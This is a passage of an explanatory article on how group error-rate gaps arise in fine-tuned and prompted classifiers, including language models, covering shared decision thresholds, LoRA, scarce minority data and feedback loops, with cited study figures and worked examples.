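| Gap in how often each sex gets the positive label | 7.4 points | 16.2 points |
| Same gap by race | 5.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Gap in true positive rate by sex | 9.3 points | 8.9 points |
| Gap in true positive rate by race | 9.0 points | 17.2 points |

The values in the first two rows should be larger on natural data than on the balanced sample, even if the model treats the groups identically. For example, a model might recognise 76% of high earners and wrongly label 23% of everyone else as high earners, with the same rates for both sexes. On the natural data, it would label about 39% of men and 29% of women as high earners, because a larger share of the men are high earners. On the balanced sample, the difference would be zero.

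The true positive rate gap, by contrast, compares only people who truly have the label, so changing the proportions of the sample does not change the expected signed difference between groups. The gap by sex barely moved, but the gap by race nearly doubled, and small numbers may explain part of that. A balanced sample contains 128 high earners from each racial group, while a natural one contains only about a dozen who are not white. If the true positive rate were 75% for everyone, chance alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 4 points in the balanced sample and 10 in the natural one.

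Li and colleagues conclude that balanced test sets make models look fairer than they would be in use. They are right about the rate of positive predictions, which depends on who is in the population. But for true positive rates, a balanced test set of the same size is better because it gives a more precise estimate for the smaller group.

### Large gaps without any fine-tuning

A gap in a fine-tuned model may have been there from the start. Li and colleagues also ran larger and newer models zero-shot on the income data, and all of them had sizeable gaps between men and women:

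| Zero-shot model | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rate, by sex | By race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 31.6 points | 21.9 points |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 82.4% | 28.9 points | 16.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7% | 14.2 points | 9.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.0% | 49.2 points | 33.6 points |

GPT-5 was 6.5 points more accurate than the zero-shot GPT-4o-mini, but its gap between the sexes was nearly twice as large, so a better general model does not necessarily have a smaller gap. The task's training data cannot be the cause, because the researchers neither trained the models on it nor included any of it in the prompt.

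Prompted models also make many mistakes about minority groups when they moderate online content. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) studied models that are given a written policy in the prompt and decide whether a post or a contract clause breaks it. Such policies rarely cover quoted slurs, dialect or words that a group has reclaimed. Badhe and Tiwari argue that the model then relies on associations it learned in pretraining between keywords and violations, and so flags harmless posts that mention a minority.

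Their remedy leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a list of specific rules to the prompt, with exceptions first, that another model derives from 240 to 480 labelled examples. It lowered false positive rates for posts about protected groups by up to 24.1 percentage points, so the rate with the original prompt must have been at least 24% in that case. This is a high error rate for the affected groups, but showing a gap would also require the rate for other posts.

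### A toxicity classifier before and after training

Atwood, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) come closer to a before-and-after test in *Inducing Group Fairness in LLM-Based Decisions*. They used PaLM 2 S, a Google language model, to detect toxic online comments in the CivilComments dataset. In the zero-shot version, the model scored "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether a comment was toxic. In the fine-tuned version, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the model's final representation of each comment and left the language model unchanged.

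Groups were compared by false positive rate, which is how often the classifier called a harmless comment toxic. Comments were grouped by the religion they mentioned, not the writer's religion, and comments about Christians were the reference group.

| Comments about | Ratio of false positive rates, zero-shot | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Jews | 1.48 | 1.71 |

Training made the classifier more accurate overall and increased both ratios. (The paper's introduction attributes the higher ratios to prompting with examples, but its results section attributes them to the trained classifier.) This is one of the clearer cases of a gap growing. Because the representation stayed fixed, the growth must have come from how the new output layer used it or from where the threshold fell.

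The ratios do not show whether harmless comments about Muslims were wrongly flagged more often than before. The ratio can grow while both false positive rates fall and the difference between them shrinks, as in the estimates for the income classifier. This is common when a classifier starts assigning a label less often. A fair comparison would set both versions to the same overall false positive rate.

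### Hate speech, occupations and tweets

In *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2024) compared prompted language models with small fine-tuned classifiers on three tasks. The first was detecting toxic posts, with groups defined by the race the post targeted. The second was predicting a person's occupation from a short biography, with men and women as the groups. The third was classifying tweets as happy or sad, with African-American English and Standard American English as the groups.

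The table gives the largest difference in true positive rate between any two groups, in percentage points. It also gives the F1 score, a performance measure from 0 to 100 that here weights each label equally. The fine-tuned models were BERTweet for posts and tweets and RoBERTa for biographies, both relatives of BERT. Flan-UL2 is a Google model that had already received general training in following instructions.

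| Task | Fine-tuned classifier | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | Flan-UL2, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | F1 72.7, gap 60.0 | F1 61.3, gap 14.4 | F1 60.9, gap 29.0 |
| Occupations | F1 79.6, gap 8.8 | F1 84.6, gap 12.6 | F1 86.7, gap 7.2 |
| Tweets | F1 76.6, gap 16.1 | F1 44.8, gap 2.4 | F1 69.5, gap 0.4 |

On toxic posts, the fine-tuned classifier performed best overall but had by far the largest gap. GPT-3.5 with ten examples in the prompt did slightly better than zero-shot, with F1 scores of 67 to 69 and gaps of 18 to 26 points, so weak performance alone does not explain its smaller gap. On occupations, the fine-tuned classifier's gap was between those of the two prompted models.

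These results do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models are also much smaller and were pretrained differently. The 60-point gap is the largest difference among several racial groups, and sampling error tends to exaggerate the largest difference. When Aguirre and colleagues added a penalty for unequal true positive rates to the training loss, the gap fell to 13.1 points and the F1 score rose slightly, to 73.2.

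The tweet training data was balanced, with 40,000 tweets for each combination of dialect and sentiment. The fine-tuned BERTweet classifier still had a 16-point gap, while zero-shot Flan-UL2 had almost none and scored only 7 points lower on F1. Balancing the training data therefore does not guarantee equal error rates. Sentiment may be harder to detect in one dialect, or BERTweet may have learned a poorer representation of that dialect in pretraining.

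### Does low-rank adaptation make gaps worse?

The fine-tuning method could also affect error gaps. LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, so it might use its limited capacity for the majority's examples. Two studies from 2024 examined this and reached different conclusions.

Much of a language model consists of large matrices of weights. If *W*<sub>0</sub> is one of the original matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA replaces it with

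*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + *BA*

Here *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. Training changes only *A* and *B*. The number *r* is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the adaptation can use to change the layer's output. Developers usually keep it small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did after pretraining.

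Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, argue that a low rank keeps the model too close to its pretrained state. They fine-tuned two older models, GPT-2 and OPT 1.3B, to classify the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) and of short sentences (SST-2). They made one group smaller by removing examples, and then measured the difference in accuracy between the groups. These are the gaps, in percentage points, at one of two levels of imbalance:

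| Method | GPT-2, IMDb | GPT-2, SST-2 | OPT 1.3B, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 2 | 7.8 | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

The pattern is clear for GPT-2 and almost absent for the larger OPT 1.3B. At the other level of imbalance, GPT-2's gap on IMDb was 14.5 points with rank-2 LoRA, 11.2 with full fine-tuning and slightly smaller, at 10.3, with rank-64 LoRA.

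A wider gap did not always mean worse results for the minority. On SST-2, GPT-2's accuracy on the minority differed by at most a tenth of a point between rank-64 LoRA and full fine-tuning, but the gap was 7.5 points with LoRA and 2.1 points with full fine-tuning. Almost all of that difference must come from accuracy on the majority.

There are other reasons to treat the results carefully. IMDb and SST-2 are sentiment-labeled text datasets, so the "minority" appears to be the rarer label rather than a group of people, which would make this mainly a study of class imbalance. The figures for OPT 1.3B on IMDb are identical at both levels of imbalance, which suggests a copying error. Most experiments were run only once.

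Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, found no consistent pattern. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, both several times larger than OPT 1.3B, to detect hate speech. They grouped the text by the gender, race, religion or sexuality of the people it targeted, in four sets of about 6,000 to 14,000 examples each. They also fine-tuned two image models to classify faces by gender and by age, and compared results across races. Each comparison used five random seeds.

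LoRA was generally about as accurate as full fine-tuning on the worst-served group. On hate speech about religions, the method that looked fairer could change with the base model. Ding and colleagues found cases in which LoRA was less fair. With ViT-Base, the smaller image model, it was less accurate at judging the ages of Black people, but the difference disappeared when they switched to the stronger Swin-v2-Large and changed nothing else.

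Rank made little difference either. When Ding and colleagues varied it from 0 to 768 in a ViT-Base model that classified faces by gender, neither accuracy nor the error-rate gap changed much. In a translation task, gender bias stayed roughly constant once the rank was high enough to produce good translations.

That threshold could reconcile the two studies. A low rank could widen gaps when it leaves the model unable to learn the task properly, and make no difference once the model has enough capacity. A stronger pretrained model needs less change to learn a task, so a lower rank is enough. This would explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-2, weak in OPT 1.3B and inconsistent in the 7B models. Ding and colleagues also chose settings in which LoRA matched the overall performance of full fine-tuning, which excludes cases where LoRA learned less.

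The difference in groups could be another reason. A model that has not finished learning may predict the more common label too often, which directly lowers its accuracy on the rarer one. Its accuracy on hate speech about a less common religion would not necessarily fall in the same way, as long as both labels occur for every religion. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the rank and the model size on the same data, once with a rare label and once with a rare group.

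### Survey answers from small subgroups

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer survey questions as a typical member of a subgroup of Singapore's population, such as Malays aged 55 to 64. The 214 questions covered topics such as religion, trust and politics. The correct label was the subgroup's most common answer in the World Values Survey, which had 2,012 respondents in Singapore.

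In one study, researchers used LoRA to fine-tune seven open models on 50 subgroups, then tested them on 48 combinations absent from training. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 62.4%. Because accuracy counts all wrong answers equally, they also measured how far each answer was from the correct one, as a fraction of the question's scale.

Tan and colleagues measured disparity as the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup values, divided by the highest. This relative gap shrank from 0.240 to 0.179 on average for accuracy, but grew from 0.280 to 0.336 for error size. They conclude that fine-tuning widened disparities and that measuring accuracy hid this.

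The conclusion depends on dividing by the highest value. Tan and colleagues also report results for 13 combinations of age and ethnicity, averaged over the seven models, from which one can calculate both kinds of gap:

| Age and ethnicity subgroups | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest accuracy | 48.9%, 38.1% | 67.7%, 55.2% |
| Difference | 10.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Difference divided by highest accuracy | 22% | 18% |
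| Largest and smallest error | 0.313, 0.232 | 0.215, 0.145 |
| Difference | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Difference divided by largest error | 26% | 33% |

The relative gap between subgroups shrank for accuracy but grew for error size, while the absolute gap grew for accuracy and shrank for error size. Every subgroup improved on both measures, so the only disagreement is over how evenly they shared the improvement.

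Fine-tuning raised accuracy by a similar amount across subgroups, so those that started lowest did not catch up, and most of the original ranking remained. The three lowest subgroups gained 18.1 points on average, the same as the three highest. Malays aged 35 to 44 started lowest and gained 18.8 points, close to the overall average of 18.5. Malays aged 55 to 64 started second lowest and gained 15.5 points, the least of any subgroup. Indians aged 35 to 44 started third lowest and gained 20.0 points, one of the largest increases.

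Some of the remaining gap may come from the labels, because the most common answer among 41 Malays aged 35 to 44 is less certain than the most common answer among 271 Chinese people of the same age. Tan and colleagues found no relationship between a subgroup's size and how far its top answer led the runner-up, but the same lead is weaker evidence in a smaller sample.

Unequal numbers of training examples cannot be the direct cause, because each of the 50 subgroups contributed the same 214 questions. Tan and colleagues suggest that pretraining made some subgroups easier to learn. An imbalance within subgroups could also contribute. About 77% of the respondents were Chinese, and only 9 of the 50 training subgroups specified an ethnicity. The rest pooled everyone of a given age, sex or religion, so many of their most common answers would largely reflect Chinese respondents. Among people aged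 55 to 64, for example, the survey had 306 Chinese respondents and 46 Malays. A model that learned that age group's views from the pooled answers would tend to be wrong about older Malays wherever they disagree with older Chinese people.

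## How one shared decision rule favours the larger group

A classifier can favour the larger group even if it has unlimited training data and isn't a neural network. If two groups have different best decision rules and the classifier must use one rule for both, minimising the average loss puts that rule close to the larger group's best rule.

### One threshold for two groups

Suppose a classifier gives each person a score and labels everyone above a threshold positive. Half of each group is truly positive. Scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 1, but they run one point higher in the minority:

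| | Average score, truly negative | Average score, truly positive | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (90%) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minority (10%) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each group's best threshold is halfway between its two averages and gives an error rate of 15.9%.

Let the classifier start with a threshold of 0.5, where both groups have an error rate of 18.8%. Fine-tuning then moves the threshold *t* to the point that minimises the average error,

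*E*(*t*) = 0.9 · *E*<sub>maj</sub>(*t*) + 0.1 · *E*<sub>min</sub>(*t*)

The majority's error rate is *E*<sub>maj</sub>(*t*) = ½[Φ(−1 − *t*) + Φ(*t* − 1)], where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The minority's curve has the same shape, shifted one point to the right. The average error is lowest at about *t* = 0.08.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.08 | Separate thresholds |
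|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 18.8% | 16.8% | 15.9% |
| Majority error | 18.8% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Minority error | 18.8% | 24.8% | 15.9% |
| False positive rate, majority and minority | 7%, 31% | 14%, 47% | 16%, 16% |
| True positive rate, majority and minority | 69%, 93% | 82%, 97% | 84%, 84% |

Fine-tuning made the classifier more accurate overall but worse for the minority. The gap in false positive rates grew from 24 points to 33, while the gap in true positive rates shrank from 24 to 15, so a study that measured only true positive rates would report an improvement. The starting threshold was also unfair by some measures, because the classifier was equally accurate for both groups but made very different kinds of mistakes for each.

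The threshold stops just short of the majority's optimum because the majority's error curve is flat there. Moving from 0 to 0.08 costs the majority less than a tenth of a point and saves the minority 1.3 points. Further moves cost the majority more, and its errors count nine times as much. The balance depends on the group shares:

| Majority share | Threshold | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error |
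|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| 75% | 0.22 | 16.4% | 22.6% | 18.0% |
| 90% | 0.08 | 15.9% | 24.8% | 16.8% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 15.9% | 26.0% | 16.0% |

Most of the rise in the minority's error rate happens before the minority's share of the data falls to a quarter. The rate can't exceed 26.1%, which is the minority's error rate at the threshold that works best for the majority.

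The loss function also affects how strongly a shared rule favours the larger group. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses an example in which a model must give everyone the same number, although one group needs −1 and the other needs 1. With squared loss, the number that minimises average loss is the mean weighted by group share, or −0.8 if the first group makes up 90%. The majority's loss is then 0.04 and the minority's is 3.24, or 81 times as much. With absolute loss, the number that minimises average loss is the median, which is −1 even if the first group is only slightly larger.

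*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example in which one input predicts the label perfectly in both groups, but in opposite directions. The most accurate linear rule that ignores group membership classifies everyone in the majority correctly and everyone in the minority incorrectly.

Giving each group its own threshold would solve the problem in the threshold example, but the law may forbid it. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex, and that lawyers commonly take this to rule out separate models for different groups. Yet the best lending rule may well differ between groups, because credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups.

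### When one rule costs nothing

The mechanism is absent when a single rule within the model's reach is best for both groups.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, work out when this happens. They compare the best possible classifier that does not receive group membership as an input with the best pair of separate classifiers, and judge both by the group that does worse. To set aside the problem of scarce data, they assume that the developer knows the true distributions. Separate classifiers then have no advantage in two situations:

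- The same input implies the same probability of a positive label in both groups.
- The groups' inputs never overlap, so one sufficiently flexible classifier can follow a different rule in each region.

Separate classifiers help most when similar inputs tend to go with different labels in each group. In the threshold example, a person with a score of 0.5 has a 73% chance of being truly positive in the majority group and a 27% chance in the minority group. Any single label for that score will be wrong for most people with that score in one of the groups.

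Wang, Hsu and colleagues also show why overall accuracy is a poor guide to a shared rule's errors on the minority. They measure loss as the distance between the predicted and true probabilities. If *p* is the minority's share and *D* is the average difference between the two groups' probabilities over the minority's inputs, separate classifiers can lower the average loss by at most *p* · *D*. For a 10% minority with an average difference of 0.3, this is only 0.03, even though the shared rule may be badly wrong for that group.

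### Can a large model use a different rule for each group?

To escape the conflict, a model needs enough information to tell the groups apart and enough flexibility to act on it.

In the threshold example, even a simple linear model could avoid this problem if group membership were an input, because one extra weight would shift the minority's threshold by a point. The extra weight would not be enough in the example from Dwork and colleagues, where the input has opposite meanings in the two groups. It would move the threshold without reversing which side of it is classified as positive, so no linear rule can beat guessing in both groups at once.

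Dwork and colleagues call the worst-case penalty for sharing a model the "cost of coupling". They prove that this penalty is at least 25 percentage points of error for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size, even when group membership is an input. Trees of unlimited size have no penalty because they can branch on the group and then follow separate rules. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) points out that a rich enough model with group membership as an input is equivalent to separate classifiers, and can still share what it learns where the groups' best rules agree.

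Flexibility is useless without information. If the score is the only input in the threshold example, no classifier of any size has a lower average error than the 0.08 threshold. Now suppose that a large model also picks up a clue in the input, such as a dialect word, that points to the right group 90% of the time and is otherwise unrelated to the score and the label. Where the clue points to the minority, the two groups are equally common, because a tenth of the majority is as large as nine tenths of the minority. The best threshold there is 0.5, and it is about 0.01 elsewhere. These are the results:

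| Information about the group | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 24.8% | 16.8% |
| Clue that is right 90% of the time | 16.2% | 19.5% | 16.5% |
| Group known exactly | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

A good clue removes more than half of the minority's extra error, but a clue that is right 68% of the time hardly helps, leaving the minority's error at about 24.1%.

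Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, study the effect of model size when inputs don't reveal which group an example belongs to. The groups have identically distributed inputs but different true relationships between input and outcome. In a model resembling a two-layer neural network with a random first layer, having more parameters than training examples always improved predictions for the minority. In an ordinary linear model with little noise in the data, it made them worse. These results only compare larger models with smaller ones, and even the largest model must give the same answer to a given input whichever group it comes from.

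*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general theoretical reason to expect large networks to adapt to groups. It concerns calibration, which means that about 70% of the people given a 70% probability of a positive label really have it. Suppose a small network can identify a group whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low. Adding the small network to the main one as a correction would lower the average loss and make the main network only slightly larger. The loss can't keep falling noticeably as the network grows, so at most sizes no such correction is left to make. At those sizes, the network with the lowest loss is close to calibrated on every sizeable group that a small network can identify.

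The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups because the theorem limits a group's average miscalibration multiplied by its share of the population. Keeping a 10% minority's average miscalibration within 10 percentage points requires a limit of 0.01. If the small network has 100 nodes, the theorem then allows about a million network sizes at which the guarantee may fail. The theorem also concerns the lowest loss that a network of a given size could reach, not the loss that training reaches on finite data. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that optimisation automatically produces fairness.

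The practical evidence is more encouraging. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested models ranging from decision trees to fine-tuned language models with 90 million parameters. They report that models with good overall calibration tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too, which suggests that many models adapt to groups to some extent.

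A fine-tuned model may be less flexible than its size suggests, particularly when training changes only the last layer. Dwork and colleagues trained one linear classifier for both men and women to recognize suits from the features that a pretrained image network produced. The training data had 462 pictures of men in suits and only 44 of women in suits. They compared the ten women this shared classifier ranked most likely to be wearing a suit with the ten chosen by a separate classifier for women. Eight were the same, but the shared classifier's other two choices wore a tuxedo and a blazer more typical of the men in the data. Adding gender as an input did not change the shared classifier's top ten. Both approaches were 94.5% accurate in cross-validation, and they present the comparison only as an anecdote.

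### When a label is rare within a group

Even a classifier that uses the best rule for each group can have a large gap in true positive rates if a label is rarer in one group. In a modified version of the threshold example, scores have the same meaning in both groups, averaging −1 for examples whose true label is negative and 1 for those whose true label is positive. Half of the majority group is still positive, but only 15% of the minority group is.

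| | Best shared threshold (0.07) | Separate thresholds (0 and 0.87) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority error | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Minority error | 14.7% | 9.3% |
| Majority true positive rate | 82% | 84% |
| Minority true positive rate | 82% | 55% |

With a shared threshold, the true positive rates are equal. If the classifier can infer who belongs to the minority, it can use a higher threshold before giving them the rarer, positive label. This makes it more accurate for the minority overall, but it also misses 45% of the minority's actual positives and opens a 29-point gap in true positive rates. In the earlier example, inferring the group helped the minority. A developer who wants equal true positive rates therefore can't tell whether inferring the group helps or harms the minority without knowing how common each label is in each group.

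### Women surgeons and other people in the minority of their occupation

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known measurements of this kind of gap. The researchers collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained three classifiers to predict the occupation from the text, leaving out the opening sentence that states it. One classifier used the words in the biography, another used averaged word embeddings (numerical descriptions of words), and the third was a recurrent neural network, so none was a modern fine-tuned language model.

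For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues subtracted the men's true positive rate from the women's. The difference correlated strongly with the share of women in the occupation (0.82 to 0.86). Whichever gender was in the minority in an occupation tended to have the lower rate. The word-based classifier recognized 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons, who made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data.

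Part of the reason is that the classifiers used gender as evidence. If a biography would suit a surgeon or a physician about equally well, a female pronoun makes "surgeon" less likely because few surgeons are women. De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the pronouns and titles in the test biographies and removed first names, which changed 4.6% to 12.2% of the predictions, depending on the classifier. After the swap, the word-based classifier correctly identified some female surgeons it had labelled as physicians or professors.

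Training and testing without names, pronouns and titles reduced the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly the same. The remaining gaps still correlated with the share of women (0.71 to 0.74), possibly because the classifiers continued to infer gender. A separate model could predict a person's gender from the remaining text with up to 68.2% accuracy, and the neural network gave more weight to the word "women" once the pronouns were gone.

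Another possible reason is that the best decision rule for men differs from the best one for women. Men and women may specialise in different things within an occupation or describe the same work differently. A classifier trained mostly on male surgeons' biographies would then miss some female surgeons, even if it had no information about their gender. The scarcity of female surgeons in the training data can also cause errors on its own. The study does not separate these explanations.

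Modern language models show a similar pattern without fine-tuning for the task. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) put different first names into the same biographies and asked four models for the person's occupation (*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*). In occupations dominated by one gender, true positive rates were higher when the name matched that gender. Because only the name changed, differences in how men and women write can't explain the result.

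A single average can hide these gaps. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that an unmodified Llama-3.1 predicted occupations correctly for 76.4% of women and 69.2% of men. The overall difference in true positive rates was about 6 points, but the root-mean-square gap across occupations, which gives extra weight to large gaps, was 28.5 points. The test used a reduced version of the dataset, so some occupations probably had too few people for reliable estimates, which would have inflated the root-mean-square gap.

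The correlation with the share of women has drawbacks too. For example, halving every gap would leave it unchanged. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) uses the correlation as one of its measures but sensibly adds up the gaps as well.

### How a gap can shrink a group's share

If an employer used such a classifier to find candidates, the gap would alter who gets considered. Let π be the women's share of an occupation, and *T*<sub>w</sub> and *T*<sub>m</sub> the true positive rates for women and men. The women's share of the people whom the classifier correctly identifies is

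π′ = π · *T*<sub>w</sub> / (π · *T*<sub>w</sub> + (1 − π) · *T*<sub>m</sub>)

For surgeons, this gives 0.146 × 0.545 / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71), or 11.6%. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this compounding imbalance because an already underrepresented group becomes even more underrepresented.

The effect compounds if each round of selection determines the candidates for the next. With fixed true positive rates, the ratio of women to men among surgeons would fall by 23% each round, and women's share would drop from 14.6% to about 4.4% after five rounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a simulation in which the gap also changes with the group's share, and the imbalance again grew. Both calculations assume that anyone the classifier misses is permanently excluded and that nobody new arrives, so they illustrate the process and are not forecasts for the profession.

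Hashimoto and colleagues describe a related loop in which people leave by choice. They use the term "representation disparity" for high overall accuracy combined with low accuracy for a minority. Poorly served users are more likely to give up on a product, so they provide less data for the next version, which may then serve their group even worse. If *N*<sub>g</sub> is the number of users from group *g*, *r*<sub>g</sub> the fraction who stay and *b*<sub>g</sub> the number who join each round, then

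next *N*<sub>g</sub> = *r*<sub>g</sub> · *N*<sub>g</sub> + *b*<sub>g</sub>

A group's size settles where departures equal arrivals, at *b*<sub>g</sub> / (1 − *r*<sub>g</sub>), where *b*<sub>g</sub> is the number of arrivals in each period and *r*<sub>g</sub> is the fraction of members who stay. If the fraction who leave is proportional to the error rate, a group with twice the error rate of another ends up half as large, given the same number of arrivals.

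If we apply this to the original threshold example, with 90% of new users coming from the majority and a new threshold set after each round, the minority's share of users falls from 10% to about 6.5%. Its error rate, already 24.8% at the start, rises only to 25.3%. Overall error falls from 16.8% to 16.5% because the minority, which has the higher error rate, now makes up a smaller share of users. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) describes this effect. A developer could therefore see accuracy improve while the product drives a group away.

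The loop can be much stronger. In the example with groups at −1 and 1, Hashimoto and colleagues start with equal groups and assume that retention falls exponentially as squared loss rises. Equal treatment is then unstable because any small imbalance in numbers grows as the model moves toward the larger group. They also simulated a classifier for two groups with equal starting sizes and equal numbers of arrivals. A single linear rule was accurate for both groups, but the best rule for one was no better than guessing for the other. In most runs, one group shrank through chance fluctuations, and the classifier's accuracy on that group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining.

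Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from different mixes of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Each of 1,000 online workers retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects using one system, then said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user groups would change over time. When they trained the systems to minimise average loss, the simulated retention rate for the African-American English group was about 70%.

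Nobody in the study stopped using a product, and the workers typed assigned tweets that may not have been in their own dialect. The loop also requires users who can leave and a developer who retrains on data from those who stay. Pupils can't opt out of an exam grader that marks them unfairly, so an error gap in grading would not shrink their group's share of the data in this way.

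## How scarce minority examples leave larger errors

A classifier can make more mistakes on the minority group even when one decision rule suits both groups, or when the model is flexible enough to follow a different rule for each. This is because it has fewer examples from which to learn any patterns particular to the minority.

The simplest case is an average. If measurements have a standard deviation of 1, the average of *n* of them typically differs from the true value by about 1/√*n*. The error is about 0.033 for a group with 900 measurements and 0.1 for a group with 100, so the smaller group's estimate is about three times as far off. This estimation error shrinks as the data grow, but the harm from a badly placed shared threshold does not.

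### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate estimation error from the other causes of a gap. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, on a fresh sample of the same size each time. A group's average error then has three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make, because the inputs do not fully determine the outcome.
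- Bias is the error that the typical prediction adds, compared with the best rule. The word has a purely statistical meaning here.
- Variance is the error that arises because individual models depart from the typical prediction, depending on which examples they happened to get.

If *N*<sub>g</sub>, *B*<sub>g</sub> and *V*<sub>g</sub> are these parts for group *g*, then

error<sub>g</sub> = *N*<sub>g</sub> + *B*<sub>g</sub> + *V*<sub>g</sub>

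gap = |(*N*<sub>1</sub> − *N*<sub>2</sub>) + (*B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>2</sub>) + (*V*<sub>1</sub> − *V*<sub>2</sub>)|

For classification, the variance term is negative wherever the typical prediction is wrong, because a model that predicts differently is then right. The noise term needs a similar adjustment.

More data of the same kind mainly reduces variance. Reducing bias takes a more suitable model, and reducing noise takes more informative inputs. The threshold example in the previous section assumed unlimited data, so it had no variance, and the minority's extra 8.9 points of error came entirely from bias. Chen and colleagues also prove that when noise differs between groups, the only ways to close the gap are to add information or to make predictions for at least one group less accurate than they could be.

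Since the three differences can cancel each other out, a scarce group does not always have the higher error. In the 1994 census data, Chen and colleagues found a lower overall error for women, the minority, than for men. One of their methods estimated the noise at between 4% and 7% for women and between 10% and 19% for men. In a second dataset, of 25,879 intensive-care patients, 70.8% were white and 3.4% were Hispanic, but a model that predicted deaths from clinical notes had its lowest error for Hispanic patients.

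In the census data, the gaps between men and women in two error rates respond differently to more data. The random forest missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, though the margins of error overlap. This gap fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and Chen and colleagues estimate that it would level off at about 4 points with unlimited data. They estimate that the gap in false positive rates would level off at about 8 points, which was already its size (11.1% for men and 3.3% for women). Collecting more records of the same kind would therefore do little to narrow the false positive gap.

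Missing inputs may explain some of the remaining error gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available inputs explain managers' salaries better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories might help.

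### How a group's loss falls with more examples

Some of what a model learns from one group is useful for the other. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe this with a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as data grow. If *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of examples from group *g* and *n* the total number, the group's loss is approximately

*L*<sub>g</sub> = *a*<sub>g</sub> / *n*<sub>g</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + *b*<sub>g</sub> / *n*<sup>*q*</sup> + *c*<sub>g</sub>

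The first term covers what the model can learn only from the group's own examples, and the second covers what it can learn from examples from any group. The last term is error that more data cannot reduce, which includes noise and any lasting bias. The exponents *p* and *q* determine how fast the first two terms shrink.

Suppose there are 900 majority and 100 minority examples, both exponents are ½ and the floor is zero. With a separate model for each group, let the loss be 1/√*n*<sub>g</sub>, which gives 0.033 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority, as before. If one model is trained on both groups instead, and half of this loss comes from what the groups have in common, the loss becomes 0.5/√*n*<sub>g</sub> + 0.5/√*n*.

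| | Majority loss | Minority loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.0333 | 0.1000 | 0.0667 |
| One model, half in common | 0.0325 | 0.0658 | 0.0333 |
| One model, everything in common | 0.0316 | 0.0316 | 0 |

Pooling barely changes the majority's loss but cuts the minority's by a third, because the minority now has 1,000 examples instead of 100 for the common half. The remaining gap comes entirely from the other half.

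Adding 9,000 majority examples would lower the minority's loss from 0.0658 to 0.055. Adding 100 minority examples would lower it to 0.0504, about as far as an unlimited supply of majority examples could. If the dataset instead became four times as large with the same group shares, both losses and the gap between them would halve, so the minority's loss would still be about twice the majority's.

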